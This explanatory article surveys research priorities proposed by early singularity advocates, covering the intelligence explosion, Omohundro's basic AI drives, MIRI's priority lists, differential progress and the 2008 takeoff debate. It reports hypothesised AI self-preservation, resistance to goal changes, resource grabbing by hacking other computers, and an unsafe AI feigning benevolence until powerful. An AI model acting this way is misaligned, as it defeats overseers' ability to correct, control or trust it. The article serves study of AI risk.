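# Research priorities proposed for achieving a favourable technological singularity

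## Who were the early singularity advocates, and what did they say should come first?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technical progress and earlier forecasts no longer hold. From the 1960s to the early 2010s, a small group of mathematicians, programmers, philosophers and science-fiction writers treated it as a real prospect. Many of them expected a very good outcome or a very bad one, and thought that work finished beforehand could help decide which. They disagreed about which work should come first. Their proposals included the mathematics of machines that rewrite their own code, software copies of human brains, better forecasting, arms control, and raising money to fund these efforts.

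### The intelligence explosion

The argument behind most of this comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, defined as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better machine than any person could. Its successor could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later safety researchers took up this condition, which is missing from the passage as reproduced in organism.earth's web collection *All quotes from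 Irving John Good's*. Good thought the machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century.

The argument does not establish how quickly machine intelligence would improve. If each advance is harder to find than the last, the explosion may take decades or gradually stop. Advocates call the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman machine intelligence "takeoff", and much of their case for early research depends on how long it lasts.

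Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word singularity to the idea. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, credits an earlier use to John von Neumann, who apparently meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge guessed that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030. In Vinge's view, Good had not pursued the idea's most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge also thought that economic and military competition would defeat any ban. People could still set the initial conditions, but Vinge admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify and offered intelligence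 amplification (raising human intelligence by tools, interfaces or biology) only as something to consider.

"Singularity" also had a looser meaning. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* carries a 2006 conference announcement that describes the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. That could happen without any superhuman mind. The people who drew up research priorities mostly meant the narrower event that Good and Vinge described.

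### Goals, utility and the drives of a capable machine

A seed AI is an AI that starts below human level and that its programmers have designed to improve itself. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, took as the default case a single seed AI that very quickly becomes superintelligent and then has, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most able people at almost everything, including original science, sound judgement and dealing with others. This definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which is good at only one thing, and corporations, which lack the integration of a single intellect.

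If such a machine can get what it aims at, a great deal depends on the aim, and here the advocates borrowed from economics. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so that an agent can rank outcomes and pursue the best. Because actions have uncertain results, the agent weights each outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For an action *a* and possible outcomes *o*:

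EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect advanced machines to behave roughly like expected utility maximisers. Suppose a man prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He will drive in circles, spending time and energy without improving his position by his own values. Others can take his money by offering bets that he willingly accepts and is certain to lose. In a conference talk in March 2008, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro cited the expected utility theorem of economics, under which an agent avoids this kind of exploitation only if it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility. Markets and natural selection penalise faults that competitors have already found, but a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove the rest in advance.

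An agent with goals of this form also values the means of reaching them. Yudkowsky's 2001 book gives a numerical example. If an action is worth 23.75 to an agent and its omission 8.94, the action adds 14.81. Any event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to that action then has a derived value of 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29, although no programmer assigned the event any value. Self-preservation acquires value in the same way when the event is the machine staying switched on.

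Omohundro (2007) generalised the point in *The Basic AI Drives*, published the following year in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, make their goals explicit, guard those goals against modification, protect themselves, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and held that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example in the talk was a robot that values only playing chess. Being switched off would end its games, so it would give a low score to any action that allows this. It would give a high score to breaking into other computers, because more hardware means more chess. A ban on self-modification would not hold for long, because a capable planner can get around it, for instance by building a second program that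 carries the improvements.

The Singularity Institute's introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) had already described the tendency to preserve goals. In its example, a factory AI has the fixed final goal of painting cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI predicts that a changed version of itself would paint cars red. That future is worse by its present goal, so it resists the change. Omohundro allowed three exceptions to this tendency. He credited the most interesting one to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may gain by adding to its utility function a preference for retaliating even when doing so leaves it worse off, and letting its opponents see this, since the threat deters them.

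*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro's argument on the grounds that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves for which its programmers defined it. Stealing computers is not a move in that space, so it is neither good nor bad for the program. This seems right about ordinary chess engines. But Omohundro had defined an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to reach its goal, and the objection does not apply to a planner that represents electricity, people and its own off switch.

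Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the drives look less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. The AI has to compare the expected utility of conflict with that of cooperation. With invented numbers, if victory is worth 100 to it, defeat 0 and peaceful cooperation 40, fighting is the better choice only when its chance of winning exceeds 40 per cent. So a wish for resources does not by itself lead to an attack, and the danger is greatest from a machine that is already very powerful. More recently, *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, cites the behaviour of OpenAI's o1 model as a sign that the predicted drives are starting to appear. This behaviour is some evidence that the drives can appear, but much weaker evidence that almost any goal produces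 them.

Yudkowsky called the remedy Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it changes itself. Bostrom observed that a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not really a friend, and that a superintelligence with a clear and friendly top goal would, for the same reason, not deliberately discard it. The tendency to preserve goals, which makes a badly designed machine hard to correct, would therefore keep a well-designed one safe, so it was very important to get the first version right.

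### The people and the institutions

Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught AI researcher, wrote a first version of an essay on the singularity at seventeen. In July 2000, aged twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its official statements of purpose, collected in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, show a gradual move away from building AI. Until 2006 the purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. From 2007 it also included fostering a research community, and from 2010 it was to develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI and otherwise to improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology. In January 2013 the organisation took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

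Several people who worked there matter to the argument over priorities. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who wanted to get on with building general intelligence, was its director of research from 2007 to 2010 and led its work on OpenCog, an open-source AI project. Anna Salamon and Shulman wrote on strategy. Luke Muehlhauser started as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November.

The academic counterpart was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years. Its philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists worked on several risks to human survival, including AI. It closed in April 2024, after a dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy that began with a freeze on the institute's hiring and fundraising.

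Both circles reached the wider public through the Singularity Summits, annual conferences that the Singularity Institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started at Stanford in 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page puts regular attendance above 800 and lists every speaker, including Bostrom, Vinge, Goertzel, Omohundro and doubters such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Much of the programme covered other subjects, including longevity, genomics and regenerative medicine. The Institute sold the event at the end of 2012.

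The critics often moved in the same circles as the advocates. The economist Robin Hanson, who spoke at the Summits, disputed Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden takeoff, and the two debated it on a shared blog in late 2008. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, pressed for public regulation and different designs. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long argument against funding the Institute in 2012.

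### What they meant by a favourable outcome

Early advocates treated human survival as the minimum goal. The Institute's overview, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), warned that a machine indifferent to people may have other uses for the energy and matter they need to live. It dismissed the idea that robots would rebel out of resentment. Vinge also named physical extinction as a possibility, and thought it might not be the most frightening one, given how humans treat animals.

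Bostrom expected a well-motivated superintelligence to be able to end disease, poverty and environmental destruction and to offer people an indefinite lifespan. He added that it should not serve only its makers, and that every human, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He also warned of a false utopia, a state that looks desirable now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. In 2001 Yudkowsky summarised his hopes as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", with heavy stress on the word "involuntary". Vinge thought the best case was that humans become their own successors, but even this troubled him, because a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow and may end up with little fellow-feeling for the person it once was.

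Researchers who want only to prevent extinction can accept a machine that does little. To achieve the future Bostrom or Yudkowsky envisioned, they have to specify what the machine should value, which is much harder. Most of the priority lists are based on this second goal.

### Three lists of priorities

In 2010 Yudkowsky and his co-authors proposed four research programmes. They chose them on the ground that the best interventions at an early stage are those whose benefits compound over time:

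- **Friendly AI theory:** designs for machines that modify themselves while keeping stable goals.
- **Stable brain emulations:** software copies of particular people with known motivations, together with the social and legal rules such copies would need.
- **Models of AI risk:** analysis of how AI might develop and go wrong, with tools from economics, game theory, evolutionary theory and computer security.
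- **Institutional improvements:** better forecasting, better use of expert opinion, knowledge of human biases, and international cooperation to avoid an arms race.

The paper presents these as possibilities and does not rank them. It concedes that the Institute was too small to do all the work and expresses a hope to "seed" it elsewhere.

A year later the organisation had to decide how to spend its own time. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), dated August, puts the solution of open problems in Friendly AI theory first among three long-run strategies. GreaterWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* explains what qualified as such a problem: the builders of a Friendly AI must solve it, while the builders of a superintelligence with arbitrary values plausibly need not. The plan's top priorities for 2011–2012 are more mundane:

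- public-facing research on creating a positive singularity;
- outreach, education and fundraising;
- a better-run organisation;
- the Singularity Summit.

Only the first is research, and the plan justifies it partly by the credibility and donations that publications would bring. If income stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality before returning to Friendly AI research. A further $500,000 would pay for two more full-time researchers, among other things. The Institute evidently thought it lacked people and money more than ideas. The approach is defensible if the books and conferences did bring in researchers, but it also meant that the work the Institute called central could be delayed.

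Muehlhauser drew up the third list around the turn of 2012, in an online essay for readers who might take up the problems themselves. It contains roughly thirty open questions in three groups:

- **Safe AI architectures:** designs that confine a powerful AI, or that can reliably hold and pursue a safe set of goals.
- **Safe AI goals:** what those goals should be, and how to derive them from what people want.
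- **Strategy:** forecasting, which technologies to speed up or slow down, arms races, funding, and dealings with governments and companies.

He called the list very preliminary and said that none of its questions had yet been stated with mathematical precision. He also said that the order of priority was unclear. He did not know whether scarce researchers should work on controlling AI or on strategy, or whether AI was more urgent than synthetic biology. He also did not know whether ten years would yield more if everyone started research immediately or if they spent the first seven years recruiting, raising money and teaching people to reason better.

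| | Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Singularity Institute, 2011 | Muehlhauser, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the list contains | Research programmes for many fields | One organisation's activities | Open questions |
| Friendly AI theory | One programme of four | First long-run strategy; not a separate near-term priority | Most of two groups out of three |
| Brain emulation | A programme of its own | Absent | Questions under goals and strategy |
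| Outreach and funding | Outside the four programmes | Most of the near-term list | Questions under strategy |
| Arms races | Part of institutional improvements | Absent | A question under strategy |
| Order of importance | Not stated | Research first in the long run | Openly undecided |

Some of the differences arise because the lists were written for different readers: possible academic collaborators in 2010, donors in 2011, and recruits in 2012. The changing treatment of brain emulation is harder to explain this way. It went from being one of four programmes to not being mentioned within about a year. Muehlhauser then brought it back, but worried that it might produce dangerous brain-like AI first.

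None of the lists has a programme for government regulation of AI. The 2010 paper notes that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because the technology has benefits and anyone who kept developing it would gain an advantage. Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, had already complained days before the first Summit that no speaker would argue for regulation. He held that regulation would need a public movement like those for the environment and consumer safety.

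## Why should some research be finished before the machine is built?

All three lists are based on the assumption that some work has to be finished before the machine is built. The argument for this has several premises, some more important than others.

### The premises

Muehlhauser's list opens with a compressed version of the argument by Daniel Dewey, who had worked on machines that learn what to value. It has three parts:

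- **An intelligence explosion is very likely.** Hardware and software keep improving, human intelligence is probably far below the upper limit, and most AIs would have economic reasons to become more intelligent.
- **A bad explosion is the default.** What people value is complex and fragile, so an AI will share little of it unless its makers go to significant expense.
- **A good explosion is probably possible.** There is some goal that people most prefer, a suitable procedure might find it, and a machine can keep that goal while it improves itself.

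If an intelligence explosion might end human life, even a one-in-ten chance of one is reason to start research early. This applies to a slow explosion too, although it would leave more time to react.

The argument can also start from a weaker claim about bad defaults, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Econlib (2016) proposed this claim in a reply to Yudkowsky, after calling "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry because no creature or group is automatically nice. It found the weaker claim plausible, though only because many governments will build un-nice AIs on purpose, and it found that prospect no more frightening than the un-nice governments that already exist. People still disagree about whether humanity could recover from a powerful machine with bad goals, as it has recovered from bad governments.

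The claim that a good outcome is possible has the weakest support. Dewey based part of it on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the basis of expected utility theory in economics. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already consistent in certain ways, and Muehlhauser concedes in his list that human preferences are not. Dewey also relied on the tendency of capable machines to preserve their goals, which makes stable goals plausible but doesn't provide a method for achieving them. If a good outcome were impossible, though, the sensible conclusion would be never to build the machine.

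The case for finishing some research before the machine is built needs a further premise, that its makers may get only one attempt. Aircraft also needed expensive safety engineering, but much of it followed crashes that investigators could study. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) surveyed dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He held that trial and error cannot work here because nobody would be left to learn from such a disaster, and that people must therefore foresee new threats and accept the moral and economic burdens of preventing them.

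Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AI. If the first machine past some threshold determines the outcome for everyone, its builders need to succeed only once and in one place, but on the first try. Earlier tests may not reveal the danger. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, since being destroyed would prevent it from reaching its goals.

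The case for finishing some research before the machine is built depends mostly on the premise that there will be only one attempt. It also assumes that people can do useful safety work before they know how the machine will be built. If either assumption is false, it may be better to learn from early machines.

### From protective technologies to protective ideas

Bostrom's 2002 paper also proposed differential technological development, a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom thought that nobody could reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal with nanobots, microscopic robots that copy themselves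 in the wild. People can still affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Under this policy, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanobots should come before many powers can make nanobots.

In 2002 Bostrom placed superintelligence among the technologies that this policy would accelerate. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it would help with other risks. For example, it could advise on policy and shorten the period between the first dangerous nanobots and adequate defences. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky later also preferred developing AI before nanotechnology, provided that the AI was Friendly.

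In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon broadened the policy into differential intellectual progress, which prioritises risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress. The new term includes work that is not a technology, such as a proof about stable goals or a theory of what people value. They also divided AI research into work that adds capability and work that adds safety, whereas Bostrom had compared superintelligence as a whole with nanotechnology.

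They treated these differently because of an asymmetry. A dangerous machine requires only capability research, while a safe one requires both capability research and safety research. If *C* is the date when capability research has gone far enough, and *S* the date when safety research has, then:

Earliest dangerous machine = *C*

Earliest safe machine = max(*C*, *S*)

If *S* falls after *C*, there is a period in which people can build a dangerous machine but not a safe one. Faster safety research shortens this period, while faster capability research lengthens it without bringing the safe machine any closer. Yudkowsky regarded faster computers as a net loss because they reduce how much someone needs to understand to build an AI but do nothing to make it Friendly.

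Slowing capability research would also shorten the period. But Yudkowsky thought that a small group can speed up a desirable technology by itself, whereas slowing a dangerous one requires the cooperation of most of the people involved, and stopping it usually requires everyone's. An institute with a handful of staff could realistically only try to speed up desirable technology.

### A worked example

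The following example is constructed for illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *D* = *S* − *C* be the number of years by which safety work finishes after the machine arrives. Suppose that *D* follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 10. On average safety work is late, but the uncertainty is large enough that it may be early. It is ready in time if *D* is below zero:

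P(*D* < 0) = Φ((0 − 5) / 10) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31%

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Suppose extra research means the safety work is finished *g* years sooner, but also that the machine is built *k* years sooner, because some of the results help anyone building AI. The mean of *D* then becomes 5 − *g* + *k*.

| Change | Mean of *D* (years) | Chance that safety is ready |
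|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 31% |
| Safety 3 years sooner | 2 | 42% |
| Safety 3 years sooner, machine 1.5 years sooner | 3.5 | 36% |
| Safety 3 years sooner, machine 3 years sooner | 5 | 31% |
| Safety 3 years sooner, machine 5 years sooner | 7 | 24% |
| Machine 3 years later | 2 | 42% |

Extra research improves the odds only if it brings forward the completion of safety work by more than it brings forward the machine. A project that finishes safety work three years sooner still makes matters worse if it also makes the machine arrive five years sooner. Delaying the machine by three years has the same effect as finishing safety work three years sooner, which is why Bostrom's policy includes slowing some technologies as well as speeding up others.

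The benefit also depends on how far safety is expected to lag behind the machine. If the mean lag were 30 years instead of 5, finishing safety three years sooner would raise the probability that it comes first only from about 0.13 to 0.35 per cent. Someone who thinks safety is decades behind should care much more about a long delay to the machine than about a modest increase in safety research.

The example leaves out two things that matter in practice. Half-finished safety work may still prevent some disasters, and builders may ignore finished work.

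### Can safety and capability be separated?

The argument for ordering research is strongest when *k* is close to zero, and its early advocates knew that *k* often would not be. Muehlhauser warned that most of the work on safe architectures in his list would bring both Friendly and unfriendly AI closer, and would make unfriendly AI easier in particular. He still followed Dewey in thinking the work unavoidable, because without it people could build only unfriendly AI.

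In the example, a project of this kind may reduce the chance of being ready and still be necessary, because the safety work can't be finished without it. The order of safety research therefore matters. Researchers can begin with the parts that help capability least, such as forecasting or the study of what people value, and leave the parts of machine design that help it most until later or keep them private. For this reason, Muehlhauser's list includes the question of which of its problems are safe to discuss.

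A more radical view, given in a reply to Shane Legg under Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, is that Friendly AI problems are general AI problems with many of the possible solutions ruled out as unstable. On this view, doing the right thing is the AI itself rather than a module added to it. If this is correct, a safety team is a capability team with stricter standards, and it cannot finish its work much before it could build the machine. The question of what to research first then becomes a race to finish before somebody less careful builds their own machine.

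This probably overstates how closely the priority lists as a whole are connected to building an AI, since better forecasts and international agreements do not show anyone how to build one. The argument is much more persuasive for theories of self-modifying machines, which the Singularity Institute put first.

### Work whose benefits compound

Yudkowsky and colleagues accepted that learning how to reduce the risks will become easier as advanced AI gets closer, which is a reason to wait. They responded by choosing early work whose benefits accumulate.

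Training researchers is the clearest case of work that needs to start early. In a chapter written in 2006, Yudkowsky cited the rule that nobody achieves outstanding performance in a field without at least ten years of effort. The knowledge relevant to Friendly AI was spread over decision theory, evolutionary psychology, probability theory and several other fields, and no curriculum brought it together. People would therefore have to start studying full-time years before they were urgently needed. Yudkowsky did not think a large sum of money could make up for a late start, because he expected $100 million in grants to lead a thousand scientists to rewrite their proposals to look relevant and produce a mess of false solutions. He preferred multi-year grants for young researchers who were already interested.

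*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for early work. It models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers during an 18-month takeoff. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger at every later point, so knowledge gained early protects more of the remaining period. When 50 per cent of computing power goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Moving computing power from customers to safety, with the ratio of safety to customer use highest at the start, reduces this to 51 per cent. If the assumed chance is instead 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

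Gan presents these figures as the results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, not as estimates of the actual danger. The advice to start early also depends on the model's assumptions. Earlier growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner can imply the opposite, with societies moving resources towards safety as they get richer. Gan's model assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, that losing services is equally harmful at every date, and that learning depends on the share of computing power used for safety rather than the amount. A company loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how safety research works, unless that research also advances capability.

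A companion model, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), includes a reason to delay research. Later research may be more productive, and less development remains that could make its results less valuable. Extra time helps only if researchers use it to develop protections, and nobody knows how productive they will be.

In Gan's model, "early" means the first months of a takeoff, when researchers already have advanced systems to study. The model therefore offers little support for mathematics done in 2010 about a machine of unknown design. The value of work done so far ahead depends mainly on how quickly its results go out of date. Trained people and working institutions can adapt to a new kind of machine more easily than researchers can adapt a theorem about the old kind.

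### Can researchers finish before they have a system to study?

Yudkowsky took seriously the objection that nobody yet knew enough to make progress on Friendly AI. He replied that the work was necessary even if researchers were unprepared for it, and that those who could not make progress needed to learn enough to do so as fast as possible. This is a fair answer to anyone who would ignore the problem. But the fastest way to learn may be to build more capable systems and study them, which the argument was supposed to postpone.

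Yudkowsky had another reason to start early. He thought engineers could not invent Friendliness when they needed it and add it to a finished design. He feared that the field would develop powerful techniques that could produce only unfriendly AI, and that making a Friendly one would mean redoing decades of work. Neural networks worried him because their users cannot tell how the networks make decisions.

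In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from October 2013, two machine-learning researchers questioned this. Jacob Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers put into safety, the later in development engineers could add it. Building safety in from the beginning would take the least technical work but much more outreach, because the builders would have to be persuaded before they started. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked about a vision system of the kind Google might build. He doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained a component nobody fully understood.

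Yudkowsky thought the overall architecture of a Friendly AI had to be safe from the ground up, but he conceded that not every part did. He was basically happy to include a well-understood statistical learning method if it only supplied information. He wanted much more rigour for any part that chooses actions, and above all for parts that change the system's own code, where one error could permanently alter the system's purpose. He thought that pieces of a large AI built without this concern for safety might be reusable in a Friendly one, but that developers probably could not add Friendliness to the whole system afterwards.

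In the same conversation Muehlhauser guessed that the easiest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks, and nobody designed them around a theory of stable goals. This is close to the outcome Yudkowsky feared. It also shows the weakness of trying to finish safety work in advance, because work for one architecture may be of little use if companies choose another. Steinhardt's scale seems a better guide here, since it allows for methods engineers can add late.

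### One attempt or many?

AI companies now release a succession of models, which makes the case for trial and error stronger than Bostrom allowed in 2002. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the one before, its faults should appear while it is still too weak to do irreparable harm. Researchers can correct them, check the corrections on the next model, and learn about the systems that companies actually build. On this view, much of the important safety work cannot be done until the machines exist.

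The approach depends on capability rising without large jumps. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), makes this one of its five core assumptions, but only "given continuous inputs" of computing power and research effort. It also assumes that AI could automate research and so accelerate its own improvement. If both assumptions hold, capability could rise smoothly with research effort while the effort itself grows so fast that a year's worth of small steps takes a few weeks. Researchers would then have many attempts but little time between them.

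Lessons from weak models are useful here only if they also apply to strong ones. In the 2013 conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky accepted that a thousand successful trials are good evidence about the next trial if all of them come from the same distribution. He denied that this covers superintelligence, because a system that has behaved well ten thousand times in simulation will face different conditions and have new options when it acts in the real world. Steinhardt doubted that a system could suddenly suggest something terrible after ten thousand good decisions, because a system that fragile would not work well in the first place. That is a good reason to expect incompetence to show up early, but it is less reassuring about a competent system with bad goals, because those goals need not harm its performance.

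Some of the people who most doubt trial and error have shifted from trying to speed up safety research to trying to stop capability development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the field cannot reliably predict when systems will become dangerous, so development has to stop before anyone trains one that is. It would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms could make up for limits on hardware. Bostrom had expected bans to fail when one breach could be fatal, but the proposal concludes from the same danger that enforcement has to be global. His doubts also apply less to AI now than they did in 2002, because they concerned technologies that need no rare materials or large plants. Training a leading model now takes a great deal of specialised hardware, which, as Gan notes, others can detect and count.

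A long ban also has drawbacks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines them, considering only people who are already alive. Suppose they can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because it would cure ageing. If *x* is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, launching raises their life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. Waiting can still be better if safety research reduces *x* in the meantime. But the best delay is usually under ten years, and it is short both when safety improves very quickly and when it hardly improves at all.

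In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is about whose lives count. Bostrom recalls that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk and future generations count too. Most early advocates cared about those generations, so the new calculation does not refute their reasons for finishing safety research first, though it does show what they were asking of people who might die during the wait.

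For many of the parameter values he tries, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to general AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The pause would let researchers study the actual machine, but the machine must be safe to keep while they study it. The 2025 treaty proposal would stop development earlier, on the grounds that training itself is dangerous. Gan likewise includes a risk that comes with every gain in capability, however slow. If that risk is large, a pause before deployment comes too late, and researchers need to finish the most important safety work before the last training run begins.

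## Does the case depend on machine intelligence rising suddenly?

The premise that humanity gets one attempt at superintelligence is most convincing if a single project pulls far ahead of everyone else within days or weeks, because no court or competitor could then correct its machine. If capability instead rises over decades in many places at once, legislatures have time to respond, and a badly designed machine faces others as strong as itself. Work on the design of the first machine therefore matters most if the rise is sudden and local, while work on law, markets and institutions matters more if it is gradual and widespread.

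Speed and concentration can also vary independently. An economy of machines could double every few months with thousands of firms sharing the growth, or one laboratory could build a decisive lead over ten years. Speed limits how long people have to react, and concentration affects whether anyone is still strong enough to do so.

### A simple model of growth

A one-line growth model shows what a sudden rise requires:

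dI/dt = c · I^r

Here *I* is the machine's level of intelligence, *dI/dt* is the rate at which it improves, and *c* sets the initial pace. The exponent *r* is the return on reinvestment. Doubling the machine's intelligence multiplies its rate of improvement by 2^r.

If *r* is below 1, the machine keeps improving but its percentage growth falls. If *r* equals 1, percentage growth stays constant, as with compound interest. If *r* is above 1, percentage growth itself rises, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. With *I* = 1 at the start and *c* = 0.1 a year, the model gives these levels:

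| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | diverges |

The model stops applying before intelligence reaches infinity, because chips, electricity or something else will run short first. But the growth in the right-hand column is alarming well before then, since intelligence takes ten years to reach four times its starting level and then rises a hundredfold in the next nine.

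Nobody knows the value of *r*, and early data are little help because after five years the highest and lowest levels differ by about 14 per cent, which a noisy test could easily miss. Intelligence also has no natural unit. If a test reports the logarithm of *I*, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and *r* appears to be 0. Nor may *c* stay constant. A company that keeps adding chips and staff can speed up without any help from its machines, and an observer who ignores this will overestimate *r*.

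### The debate of 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a debate about "foom", a slang word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson opened the debate in November 2008 by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three such bursts in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

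The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although Engelbart had a skilled team and understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds would be different.

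Hanson drew a second argument from economic history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of its rivals, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between the winners and everyone else. He attributed the smaller gaps mainly to leaks of information, which increase when competitors share standards and can copy one another. People who fear that one competitor will dominate should therefore want rivals to share standards, depend on each other for supplies and own parts of each other. This advice conflicts with the early advocates' wish to keep some results private, since secrecy helps the leading competitor keep its lead.

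Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors and added others, including "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought such factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Better software made Engelbart's programmers more productive but did not improve their brains, whereas a machine that redesigns itself becomes a better designer. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

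Yudkowsky drew his evidence largely from evolution. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated his argument that large gains in ability did not require exponentially more selection, since evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He conceded that this version is heavily oversimplified. He also argued that insight may make progress come in large jumps, because one abstract idea can make a whole class of problems tractable. The evolutionary record is fair evidence that our ancestors' minds could easily be improved on. It is weaker evidence for a feedback loop, because natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved.

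Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would protect people. Hanson preferred to rely on law and property rather than on values designed into a machine. People who own part of a growing economy can do well even when most other participants have different values, provided those participants benefit from keeping the same laws. Most people already live this way among strangers. The arrangement is less secure when one group becomes far stronger than the others. Colonial settlers, for example, often kept the law among themselves while taking the property of the people who already lived there. Yudkowsky denied that one mind's dominance had to be bad, because that mind could still have benevolent goals.

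Hanson's predicted future is gradual only in the sense that no single machine breaks away from the rest. Yudkowsky reports that, after machines could do human work, Hanson expected the world economy to double somewhere between once a month and once a year. Even at the slowest of those rates, if a legislature took five years to pass a law, the economy would be 32 times larger by the end.

### A proposal to measure the returns

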